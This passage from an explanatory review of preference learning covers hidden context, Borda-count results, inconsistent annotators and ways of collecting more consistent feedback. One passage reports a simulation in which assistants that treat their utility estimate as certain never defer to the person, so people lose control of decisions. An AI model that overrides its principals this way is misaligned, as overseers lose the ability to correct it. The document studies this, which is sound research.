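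Another population would produce the same shares. One third always prefers A, one third always prefers B, and one third prefers A in both known states but picks B when the state is unknown. If every preference in a known state has a strength of 1, A has the higher total expected utility, so the score of −0.69 is wrong. A reward model trained on the labels from the unknown state cannot distinguish this population from the first one.

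The three-group example assumes that people always pick the output they prefer. If they instead pick with Bradley-Terry probabilities, someone with a 3-point preference follows it more often than someone with a 1-point preference. The share picking A then becomes 50.3% in each known state and 42.3% when the state is unknown, so A's misleading lead in the known states almost disappears. The noise in people's picks can therefore show how strongly they feel. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) explains that many noisy picks from one person would reveal that person's utilities, up to an added constant. But in pooled data, users are unlabelled and may each provide only one comparison, so a developer cannot separate the groups.

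### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues study a more general version of this problem. They define hidden context as any information that affects annotators' feedback but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the standard they applied, or a fact they knew about the user.

In one example, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to American colleges. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less often, which is slightly better for most users but much worse for the few who need the money.

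Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks outputs by their Borda count, named after a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda put forward in the eighteenth century. In an election, a candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival whom that voter ranks lower. For AI outputs, the Borda count is

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

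where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible outputs and $p(a,b)$ is the probability that an annotator in a randomly chosen hidden context prefers $a$ to $b$. An output's comparison with itself counts as one half.

The reason is that the best-fitting scores make each output's predicted number of wins match its actual number:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} p(a,b)$$

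The left-hand side rises with $r(a)$, so an output that wins more often gets a higher score. This argument leaves out a small adjustment that keeps the scores from growing without limit, but the result holds with it too. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each output any score. As Halpern and colleagues point out, real comparisons are sparse and the reward model must generalise across requests, which makes the rule harder to see in practice.

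Siththaranjan and colleagues also give a numerical example in which the Borda count ranks the best output second.

| Output | Utility across hidden contexts | Expected utility | Average share of wins against the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 in 60% of contexts, 0 in the rest | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 in 90% of contexts, 1 in the rest | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 in all contexts | 2 | 25% |

A has by far the highest expected utility, and 60% of annotators prefer it to each of the others. But B beats C 90% of the time, which raises B's average win rate above A's, and a Bradley-Terry fit puts B about 0.15 points ahead. The Borda count reflects only how an output ranks within each context, so A's utility of 10 counts no more than a 4 would. Ignoring the strength of preferences can hurt a minority with a great deal at stake, as with the Pell Grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues note that catering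 to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

The two rankings agree if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every output's utility. In general, though, no method can recover expected utility from comparisons alone. Suppose output A is always worth 0, and B is worth 3 or −1 with equal probability. People pick B half the time, and its expected utility is 1. If B is instead worth 1 or −3, people still pick it half the time, but its expected utility is −1.

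### Who averages over the states

The effect of the database version depends on whether the annotators know it. If they know the version but the training data omit it, the version is hidden context and the reward model averages over it. Script A still scores higher than script B after this averaging. On either version, A beats B and every output that B beats, so A's Borda count must be higher. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses the same theorem to show that the learned scores preserve the order of two sequences of actions if people rank them the same way in every hidden context.

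If the annotators don't know the version either, they have to combine the two cases in their heads, and the reward model receives only their final pick. A pick of B doesn't show that A is better on both versions, and averaging over more picks cannot recover that information.

Siththaranjan and colleagues count irrational choices as a form of hidden context, so their theorem also covers inconsistent annotators. The theorem predicts what score a reward model will learn from these annotators' choices, but it does not identify which choices were mistakes.

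### What followed from the Borda result

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) later extended the result to DPO, which does not use a separate reward model. DPO also ranks outputs by a Borda count, measured against the alternatives the developer sampled. In the numerical example above, if A and B are equally common among the alternatives, B comes first only if C makes up more than a quarter of them. A developer could therefore change which output comes first by sampling fewer bad answers, even if nobody's preferences changed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns against treating the score as a neutral human preference, because it depends on the sampling scheme, the model of the labels and the loss function.

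Other researchers have judged the rule by the standards of voting theory. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the rule violates Condorcet consistency, which requires an option to win if a majority prefers it to each rival. Output A in the numerical example is such an option. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* shows that the Bradley-Terry model and broad generalisations of it fail basic requirements for combining preferences, and develops alternative rules. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that annotators can gain from lying. For example, someone who prefers A to B could falsely claim to prefer C to B as well, which would lower B's count.

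The format of the question can also make a less popular style score higher. In *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024), annotators choose the best of four answers, three from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. Suppose 60% prefer GPT-4's longer style and pick one of its three answers at random, while the other 40% pick the GPT-3.5 answer. Each GPT-4 answer then gets only 20% of the picks, so the standard fit scores the GPT-3.5 style 0.69 points higher. When a fitted score contradicts what most people prefer, researchers should rule out causes like this before they blame inconsistent annotators.

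Siththaranjan and colleagues propose detecting hidden context with distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of scores for each output instead of a single number. They tested it on comparisons in which half of the labels reflected helpfulness and half harmlessness, with no indication of which was which. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. One version of the new method reduced this to 13.4% when the researchers judged each answer by the low end of its range, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. When they used the average score instead, the rate was 32.1%, higher than the standard model's, so the improvement came from using the low end of the range.

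A range of scores shows when labels conflict. If annotators reliably pick Script B whenever the version is unknown, their labels agree, so the method detects no conflict.

Other remedies address differences between people. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* infers a hidden variable for each user, and *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) estimates a new person's reward function from a few comparisons. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the preferences of different groups as separate objectives and looks for models that can't be improved for one group without becoming worse for another. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* that binary comparisons are not enough when annotators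 differ in ways the data don't record.

These methods could help with the three groups described earlier, whose members want different things, but they would not correct an individual's inconsistency. If an annotator picks B whenever the version is unknown, a reward model fitted to that annotator's choices would learn that the annotator likes B.

### Forced choices between outputs that people cannot rank

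Sometimes an annotator has no preference to report. For example, an annotator comparing a cheaper travel plan with a more comfortable one may have no fixed view on how much comfort is worth. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) analyses what happens when an interface makes such a person choose anyway.

They assume that the person settles the conflict by weighting the two criteria, and that the weight varies from one occasion to the next. If the weight doesn't vary too much, the probability of picking A is roughly

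$$P(A \succ B) \approx \Phi\left(\frac{t\,d_1 + (1-t)\,d_2}{\tau\,|d_1 - d_2|}\right)$$

Here $d_1$ and $d_2$ are A's leads over B on the two criteria, $t$ is the average weight on the first criterion, and $\tau$ measures how much that weight varies. $\Phi$ is an S-shaped curve much like the one in the Bradley-Terry formula.

Suppose plan A leads by 4 on cost and trails by 3 on comfort, and the annotator's weight on cost averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A leads by 0.5 on average, but the annotator picks it only about 76% of the time. If A led by 0.5 on both criteria, its average lead would be the same, but the annotator would always pick it. The fitted score therefore depends on how much the criteria conflict as well as on which output is better overall.

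Forced choices become less predictable as the conflict between criteria grows. This differs from noise from outputs that are too similar to tell apart, which matters less as the gap between them grows.

Forced choices could also distort the three-condition test. Even if the unknown state did not affect cost or comfort, the annotator comparing the travel plans would pick A in both known-state conditions and B in the unknown-state condition about 14% of the time. A researcher would interpret this as either inconsistency or a high error rate, although Benavoli and colleagues consider such a person fully rational.

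However, the varying weight cannot explain why someone would reliably pick Script B when the version is unknown, because if A is better on every criterion and in every state, it comes out ahead whatever the weights. Benavoli and colleagues also mention research in which people first narrow down the options and then use a secondary criterion to choose among those left. An annotator who did not notice that A was better on both versions might treat the scripts as impossible to rank and then choose B for its progress messages. That would produce the same inconsistency each time, but nobody seems to have tested this explanation with AI outputs.

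Treating forced choices as noise could make an AI assistant less likely to defer to the person it learned from. Benavoli and colleagues use a model in which an assistant can act on its own, do nothing, or defer to the person. If the assistant treats its estimate of the person's utility as certain and the person's choices look noisy, deferring is never its best option. In 1,000 simulations, assistants that kept only a single best estimate never deferred. A person might therefore lose control over decisions because an interface didn't let them answer "I can't rank these".

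Benavoli and colleagues conclude that current alignment procedures are "flawed from the start" because they force people to choose. This overstates what happens in practice, since contractors in the 2017 video-clip experiments could say that two clips were impossible to compare. The paper's argument is also mathematical, and it is still unknown how often annotators face outputs they cannot rank. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises the related problem that earlier research did not establish what pooled labels measure when a prompt has several acceptable answers.

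### What choices under uncertainty can reveal

Uncertainty about the state can also make preference feedback more informative. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) considers a doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. If the diagnosis is always certain, the doctor treats exactly the patients who are having one, so these decisions do not reveal how the doctor weighs the harm of needless treatment against the harm of missing a heart attack.

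A doctor's decisions in uncertain cases reveal how they weigh treating a healthy patient against failing to treat a sick one. Let $c$ be the loss from the first error and $1-c$ the loss from the second. A doctor who minimises the expected loss treats a patient whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least $c$. If the doctor treats patients with a 25% chance but not those with a 15% chance, $c$ must be between 0.15 and 0.25.

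Laidlaw and Russell prove that an estimate of $c$ will be within $\epsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if the number of observed decisions is at least

$$\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

where $p_c$ measures how common cases near the doctor's threshold are. If every probability of a heart attack is equally common, $p_c$ is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate $c$ to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to 738. When there is no uncertainty at all, no number of decisions is enough.

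The same reasoning applies to AI outputs when each is better in a different state. Suppose one script is better by 2 points on the newer version and another is better by 6 points on the older one. Annotators who know the version pick the script that suits it. An annotator who doesn't know will pick the first script only if the newer version is at least 75% likely, and that threshold shows that the second script's advantage is three times as large. This is why the labels given when the state was unknown were more informative in the three-group example.

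For this result, Laidlaw and Russell assume that researchers know how likely each state is given what the decision-maker sees, though they acknowledge this is rarely true in practice. They also assume that the decision-maker minimises expected cost, but not necessarily over all possible rules. For instance, a doctor might ignore some test results and still make the best use of the rest. Under further conditions, researchers can recover $c$ even if they don't know which results the doctor ignores, but they may need to observe many more decisions.

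Laidlaw and Russell leave departures from expected utility, such as prospect theory, to future work. Part of the result would still hold under some of these departures. Suppose a doctor has a $c$ of 0.2 but reacts to a 10% chance of a heart attack as if it were 20%. The doctor will start treating patients when the risk is 10%, and researchers will estimate $c$ at 0.1. They will predict the doctor's decisions correctly but conclude that missing a heart attack is nine times as bad as needless treatment, when the doctor considers it only four times as bad.

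The result does not extend to the two scripts for moving customer records, because Laidlaw and Russell assume that each option is right in one of the two states, and Script A is right in both. A consistent annotator would pick A at any probability, so uncertainty about the version would reveal nothing new. An annotator who picks A when certain of either version and B in between has two thresholds instead of one, and no value of $c$ can produce that pattern. This annotator is not ignoring the version, because someone who ignored it would make the same choice in all three conditions. A developer would need picks at several probabilities, including both certain cases, to discover the second threshold.

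## Ways of asking that make feedback more consistent

Developers could try to prevent inconsistent labels by asking about each state separately, teaching annotators how to compare outputs, or letting them decline to choose. They could also give less weight to labels that look unreliable, or replace human judges with language models. Researchers developed most of these methods for other problems, so the evidence that they would reduce inconsistency across states is largely indirect.

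### Asking about each state

For the scripts that move the shop's customer records, a developer could ask an annotator which script is better on the newer version and which is better on the older one, then work out the overall preference from the two answers. If the annotator picks Script A both times, the developer records A. By the case-by-case rule, A is the right choice however likely each version is. The annotator never has to choose without knowing the version, which is when they might have switched to B.

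When the two picks differ, the developer also needs to know how strong each preference is and how likely each version is. Suppose annotators rate Script C 2 points better than Script D on the newer version and 6 points worse on the older one. If 80% of the developer's customers run the newer version, C's average lead is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.4 points. If the true figure is 60%, C trails by 1.2 points. Usage records, when available, are a better source for these probabilities than annotators, who would mostly be guessing.

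The best support for this method comes from Esponda and Vespa's experiments, in which having participants choose for the relevant case roughly halved errors in most problems. Participants still made the final choice. If the developer calculates the final choice instead, it cannot violate the sure-thing principle across the listed states. It can still be wrong if annotators misjudge a known state, for instance because they believe the claim that Script B works on all versions.

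The method at least doubles the number of questions and doesn't improve the results from consistent annotators. Someone who always favours A but errs on 15% of answers will pick A for both versions 72% of the time, B for both 2% of the time, and one of each 26% of the time. If the developer settles the split answers by tossing a coin, the result is A 85% of the time, the same as if the annotator had answered a single question. The benefit comes entirely from annotators who favour B only when the version is unknown. When they aren't told the version, they pick A 15% of the time, but combining their answers for the two versions gives A 85% of the time.

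Someone also has to list the states. Using a language model for this takes little effort, but the lists that models wrote for Malaviya's group were often incomplete. Suppose the list for the two scripts omits shops whose hosting company cancels any single change that lasts more than 30 seconds. At those shops, Script A would leave the data unchanged (worth 4) and Script B would finish the job (worth 7). A leads by 3.5 points on average across the two listed states, so including these shops would make B the better choice only if they were more than 54% of all shops. If A instead did serious damage there and trailed by 35 points, B would be the better choice if they were just over 9%.

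An annotator who answers the original question may have such a risk in mind, which a fixed list of states would hide. Developers could let annotators add states, or include "something else" as a state and ask what it might be. Developers also have to check that the outputs don't influence the state. In the tax example, a calculation that gave both answers the same chance of being checked would wrongly favour answer A.

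### Teaching the quantity that training assumes

A developer can keep the same comparison task and teach annotators to judge by the quantity the training method assumes they use. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways of doing this with a simple delivery game. A van loses points for each move, gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. Participants first learned these rules, then compared pairs of paths, most of them three moves long.

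The researchers wanted participants to judge the paths by one of three measures:

- Partial return is the number of points the van collects along the path.
- Regret is the number of points its decisions cost compared with the best possible decisions.
- Change in expected return is the number of points collected, plus any change in how many more the van can expect to collect.

Regret and change in expected return produce the same preferences when every move has a certain result. The table shows whether each intervention made people's choices match the intended measure more closely than a control group's did.

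| Intervention | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display the measure beside each path | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) | Same as regret |
| Teach people to calculate it | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) | Same as regret |
| Teach it in one game, test in another | Yes (p < 0.01) | No | Same as regret |
| Change only the question | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significantly | Same as regret |
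| Change only the question, with random moves | Not tested | Not significantly | Not significantly |

Displaying the measure shows how far people can be influenced, but it isn't practical, because a developer who could calculate the measure would already know the values the training is supposed to discover. Teaching people the measure is practical, but it took participants about twice as long and transferred poorly when the calculation was hard. In a new game, people who had learned regret found it harder to concentrate, and thought they were worse at the calculation, than people who had learned partial return. The control group's choices in the new game already matched regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

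In the experiment most relevant to uncertain consequences, the researchers added tunnels that carried the van to another tunnel chosen at random. Entering one is a good decision when the van is far from its destination, because it may come out much closer without any extra penalty. Regret gives that decision full credit wherever the van comes out, but change in expected return depends on where it comes out, so a good decision can score badly through bad luck.

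Three groups of ten people each answered a different question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The question meant to encourage judgement by regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?", and the one meant to encourage judgement by change in expected return was "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Neither wording significantly increased the kind of judgement it was meant to encourage. The "start with" question instead significantly increased judgement by regret (p < 0.05).

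Changing the question still affected what the system learned. With the "start with" question, training that assumed people judged by change in expected return produced near-optimal driving more often than with the control question. The decision-making question helped only with larger datasets. A developer therefore can't assume that a sensible-sounding question will have the intended effect, even in a game with known rules. Participants could see where the van ended up, so the experiment did not test how people choose before they know the outcome.

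All the results except those for displaying the measure come from nine or ten people per condition, after many exclusions. In the main teaching experiment, the researchers excluded nine of the 19 people in the control group and nine of the 19 who learned partial return, but only one of the 11 who learned regret. These exclusions may have left groups that differed in more than what they had learned. The significance tests also compared individual judgements, even though about 50 came from each person, so the p-values are probably too low.

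Teaching annotators a rule may shape their preferences instead of measuring them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change only how people turn their values into a choice between two paths, not the values themselves. This is a good reply for the delivery game, where everyone learned the same point values. It is harder to defend for AI answers, because annotators bring their own values and nobody can check whether the teaching changed them.

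On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), participants who learned to judge by partial return rated their agreement with the rule at 4.2 on average, compared with 6.3 for regret. The teaching still brought their choices much closer to partial return, so labels collected this way can reflect a rule that annotators follow without fully accepting it.

This objection is weaker for the sure-thing principle, because most of the people Nielsen and Rehbeck asked wanted their choices to follow it. A developer could teach annotators to imagine each database version before choosing, without telling them which script to prefer. But some people abandoned the principle when they saw it conflicted with their choices, so annotators should be free to do the same.

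### Letting annotators say "it depends"

An interface can also let annotators answer "it depends" or ask for the missing fact. This is easy to add, but the developer then has to decide how to use such an answer in training.

Suppose 100 annotators compare the two scripts without knowing the version. If they must choose, 30 pick A and 70 pick B. If the interface also offers "it depends", 50 of the 70 choose that option instead. All 50 would pick A if they knew the version, whichever it was.

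| What the developer does | Counted for A | Counted for B | A's fitted score minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't offer the option | 30 | 70 | −0.85 |
| Discards "it depends" answers | 30 | 20 | +0.41 |
| Counts each as half a vote for each script | 55 | 45 | +0.20 |
| Asks these annotators about each version | 80 | 20 | +1.39 |

All three ways of handling the new answers put A ahead, but only the follow-up question shows what these annotators would prefer if they knew the version. Discarding the "it depends" answers helps here because everyone who gave them would otherwise have picked B. If half of each group had chosen "it depends", 15 votes for A and 35 for B would remain, and the fitted score would not change.

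People may also ask for information that makes no difference, as some participants in the holiday problem may have done. An annotator might ask for the database version before comparing Scripts A and B, though a consistent annotator would choose the same script whatever the answer. The version does matter when comparing Scripts C and D. If the newer version is 75% likely, C and D are equally good on average, and learning the version before choosing is worth 1.5 points (0.25 × 6 or 0.75 × 2).

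The delivery game provides a little evidence about how often people use a "can't tell" option. In the main teaching experiment, participants chose it for 27 of 500 comparisons in the control group, nine of 500 among people taught regret and three of 500 among people taught partial return. The researchers discarded these comparisons. Teaching may have helped people decide or made them less willing to admit doubt.

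Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, taught a similar skill to language models. In one case, a model reads about a student and must decide whether to offer academic support. Unnecessary support costs 100, and failing to help a student who then drops out costs 1,000, so offering support is right if the chance of dropping out is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%. Another version gives the duration of the support instead of its cost. The model then can't calculate a threshold, so it should estimate the probability, name the missing cost and decline to decide.

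Models trained on this task learned to recognise what was missing but became worse at deciding complete cases. The researchers therefore used one model to check whether a case was complete and another to decide it, which gave the best overall accuracy for five of the six models they tested. Separating the two questions might help annotators too, but they must learn to check whether the missing fact could change the decision. The shop's request omits the database version, but an annotator who knows what each script does has enough information to pick A.

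### Discounting suspect answers

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, leave the annotator's task unchanged and give less weight to answers that look biased. They add a reliability weight $w$ to the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(w\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big), \qquad w = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big)$$

A language model reads the request, both outputs and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability $D$ that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The choice's weight falls below a half when $D$ exceeds the threshold $\theta$, and $k$ sets how sharply it falls. With $\theta$ at 0.5 and $k$ at 10, a choice with a 10% chance of bias gets a weight of 0.98, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02.

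Suppose 30% of annotators pick Script A and 70% pick Script B, and the language model gives each pick for A much more weight than each pick for B. A standard fit puts A 0.85 points behind B, but the weighted fit puts A about 3.9 points ahead. If every annotator picked B, no weights could put A ahead, because all the labels would favour B.

The researchers tested the method on questions designed to provoke biased answers. In the best-known example, people read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, and many think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The researchers paired a correct answer with a biased one and marked the biased answer as preferred in a chosen share of cases, rather than collecting labels from people. The table shows the share of correct answers after training on CogBias, the larger of their two datasets.

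| Biased labels for each correct label | Standard training | With reliability weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

The same model answered 42.4% correctly before this training, so the weighted method improved it even when most labels were wrong. The model's score on a separate test of truthfulness did not change significantly. The gains depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. The weighted method beat standard training by over 80 percentage points for all 21 biases where the judge was more than 85% accurate, but by at most one point for the four where the judge was less than 55% accurate.

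The disjunction effect would be harder to recognise than these biases. It is not among the eight biases in the smaller dataset, and a judge cannot detect it from one choice of Script B without the annotator's answers for the two known versions. A judge could notice that B is worse on both versions, but it would be evaluating the scripts rather than the annotator's reasoning. It would also discount the choice of an annotator who was misled into believing that B worked on all versions. Discounting both kinds of choice may improve the reward model, but the developer still would not know whether to correct a false claim or change the question.

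### Using language models as judges

Developers can replace human annotators with language models. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that initial studies found AI feedback much cheaper than human feedback and about as good on benchmarks, or better. Whether it is also more consistent depends on the model and how it answers.

In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested whether several families of language models satisfy four conditions that together imply expected-utility maximisation. One of these, independence, is the known-probability counterpart of Savage's P2. It requires that if someone prefers one gamble to another, mixing both with the same third gamble does not reverse that preference. Models that don't write out their reasoning before answering often failed the conditions, while models that do satisfied them more often.

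The researchers then examined the small reasoning model Qwen-3-4B more closely and found that it chose between certain sums and gambles almost exactly by expected value. It also strongly preferred a bet with known 50% odds to one with unknown odds. That preference is compatible with expected utility if the model treats the unknown odds as worse than 50%, but it breaks P2 if the model also prefers the known odds when betting on the opposite colour. As a judge, such a model might favour hedged answers whenever the request leaves out a fact. Its choices also depended on emotional wording. When prompted to feel fear, it almost never gambled, however good the odds.

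Yamin and colleagues found more basic inconsistencies in six small models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model how likely an event was, then gave it the same evidence with the penalty for each mistake. Adding the penalties changed the models' estimates, and the models often chose actions that did not follow from the probabilities they had just given. Further training made them substantially more coherent, including on subjects the training did not cover. According to the paper, earlier evaluations found frontier models imperfect but fairly coherent.

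Reasoning models may therefore be more consistent judges than people are, but neither study compared models with people on the three-condition test. The older pilot study, in which ChatGPT's first answer violated the sure-thing principle, is weak evidence about current models. Developers could easily run the test on a model judge, because it can answer hundreds of times in separate conversations with no memory of its earlier answers.

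A judge could pass the test and still give wrong answers. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, distinguishes between checking choices against an answer key and checking whether they fit together. Someone whose beliefs or values differ from those behind the key can be consistent and still disagree with it. For example, a judge that gave 20 extra points to any script with progress messages would pick Script B whether the version was newer, older or unknown. It would recommend the worse script every time without breaking the sure-thing principle.

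Consistency can make such an error more harmful. Annotators who pick B 70% of the time give it a lead of 0.85 points, while a judge that picks B 99% of the time gives it a lead of 4.6. The training used by Yamin and colleagues has the same limitation, because it teaches a model to act on its own probability estimate, whether or not it is accurate. A developer still needs an outside check on a consistent judge, such as running the scripts on both versions.

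### Whether to correct an inconsistent annotator

When an annotator picks A whenever the outcome is known but B when it is unknown, a developer could replace B with A, discount it or leave it unchanged. Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' own judgement, providing evidence, and exercising authority over how the system behaves. He uses these roles to decide how developers should select, instruct and check annotators and combine their judgements. The roles also help developers decide what to do when one person's answers conflict.

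If annotators extend the designers' judgement, their task is to answer as the designers would. Coyne places InstructGPT in this category because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences", and they selected annotators partly for agreement with their own rankings. In this case, the designers can overrule the annotator and record A. They should first check that they would pick A themselves when the version is unknown, since they may be prone to the same inconsistency.

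When annotators are asked about a fact, such as which script is more likely to leave the shop's data intact, their answers matter only as evidence of that fact. The picks for known versions are probably better evidence than the pick for the unknown version, because the annotator had fewer possibilities to consider. A developer should therefore give the picks for known versions more weight, but should first ask why the annotator chose B for the unknown version, in case they had thought of a risk that the two known cases left out. Running the scripts would be better evidence than any of the three picks.

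Annotators can also provide evidence about what a community believes or prefers, and in that case an inconsistent answer may be accurate. If most people prefer cautious wording when a fact is unknown, but would prefer a direct answer once they knew the fact, whatever it was, both preferences are part of what the developer is trying to measure. The developer can decide not to train on these answers, but should not replace one preference with the other and describe the edited labels as what people prefer.

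Correcting inconsistent judgements is hardest to justify when the annotators have authority. Coyne argues that a lone annotator has none, but that a random or representative group may have some if the designers agree to be bound by its decisions. Suppose such a group votes for direct answers in each known state and for hedged answers when the state is unknown. As the earlier example with three groups showed, a majority can reverse like this even if every member is consistent, so there may be nothing to correct. If individual members are inconsistent, the designers can point this out and ask the group to vote again. They can also ask the group beforehand whether it would accept a decision calculated from its answers for each state, but they should not replace its vote with that decision without its agreement.

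Horter and colleagues acknowledge that their method risks paternalism, because a language model decides which of people's stated preferences to trust. They reply that they reinterpret choices only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is reasonable for the Linda problem, where the popular answer is mathematically impossible. It is weaker for the sure-thing principle, since nearly half of the people at Osnabrück who had broken it broke it again after reading Savage's argument.

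The right role for annotators depends on the question. Coyne recommends treating their judgements as evidence where there is a fact to discover or a community standard to measure. He would let designers decide matters of style, and would give a representative group authority over questions such as whether a system should take a stance on a political controversy. Because one comparison can involve several kinds of question, he suggests collecting a separate judgement for each. For the two scripts, a developer could correct a mistaken judgement about which is safer without changing a representative group's decision on political questions.

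Developers should also be open about which role they have given annotators. Coyne warns that a company may call its labels independent human judgement while keeping much of the control, so that responsibility for harmful outputs appears to shift to the annotators. A company would run this risk if it presented its labels as the public's verdict but used a model judge to discount labels that the model classified as irrational.
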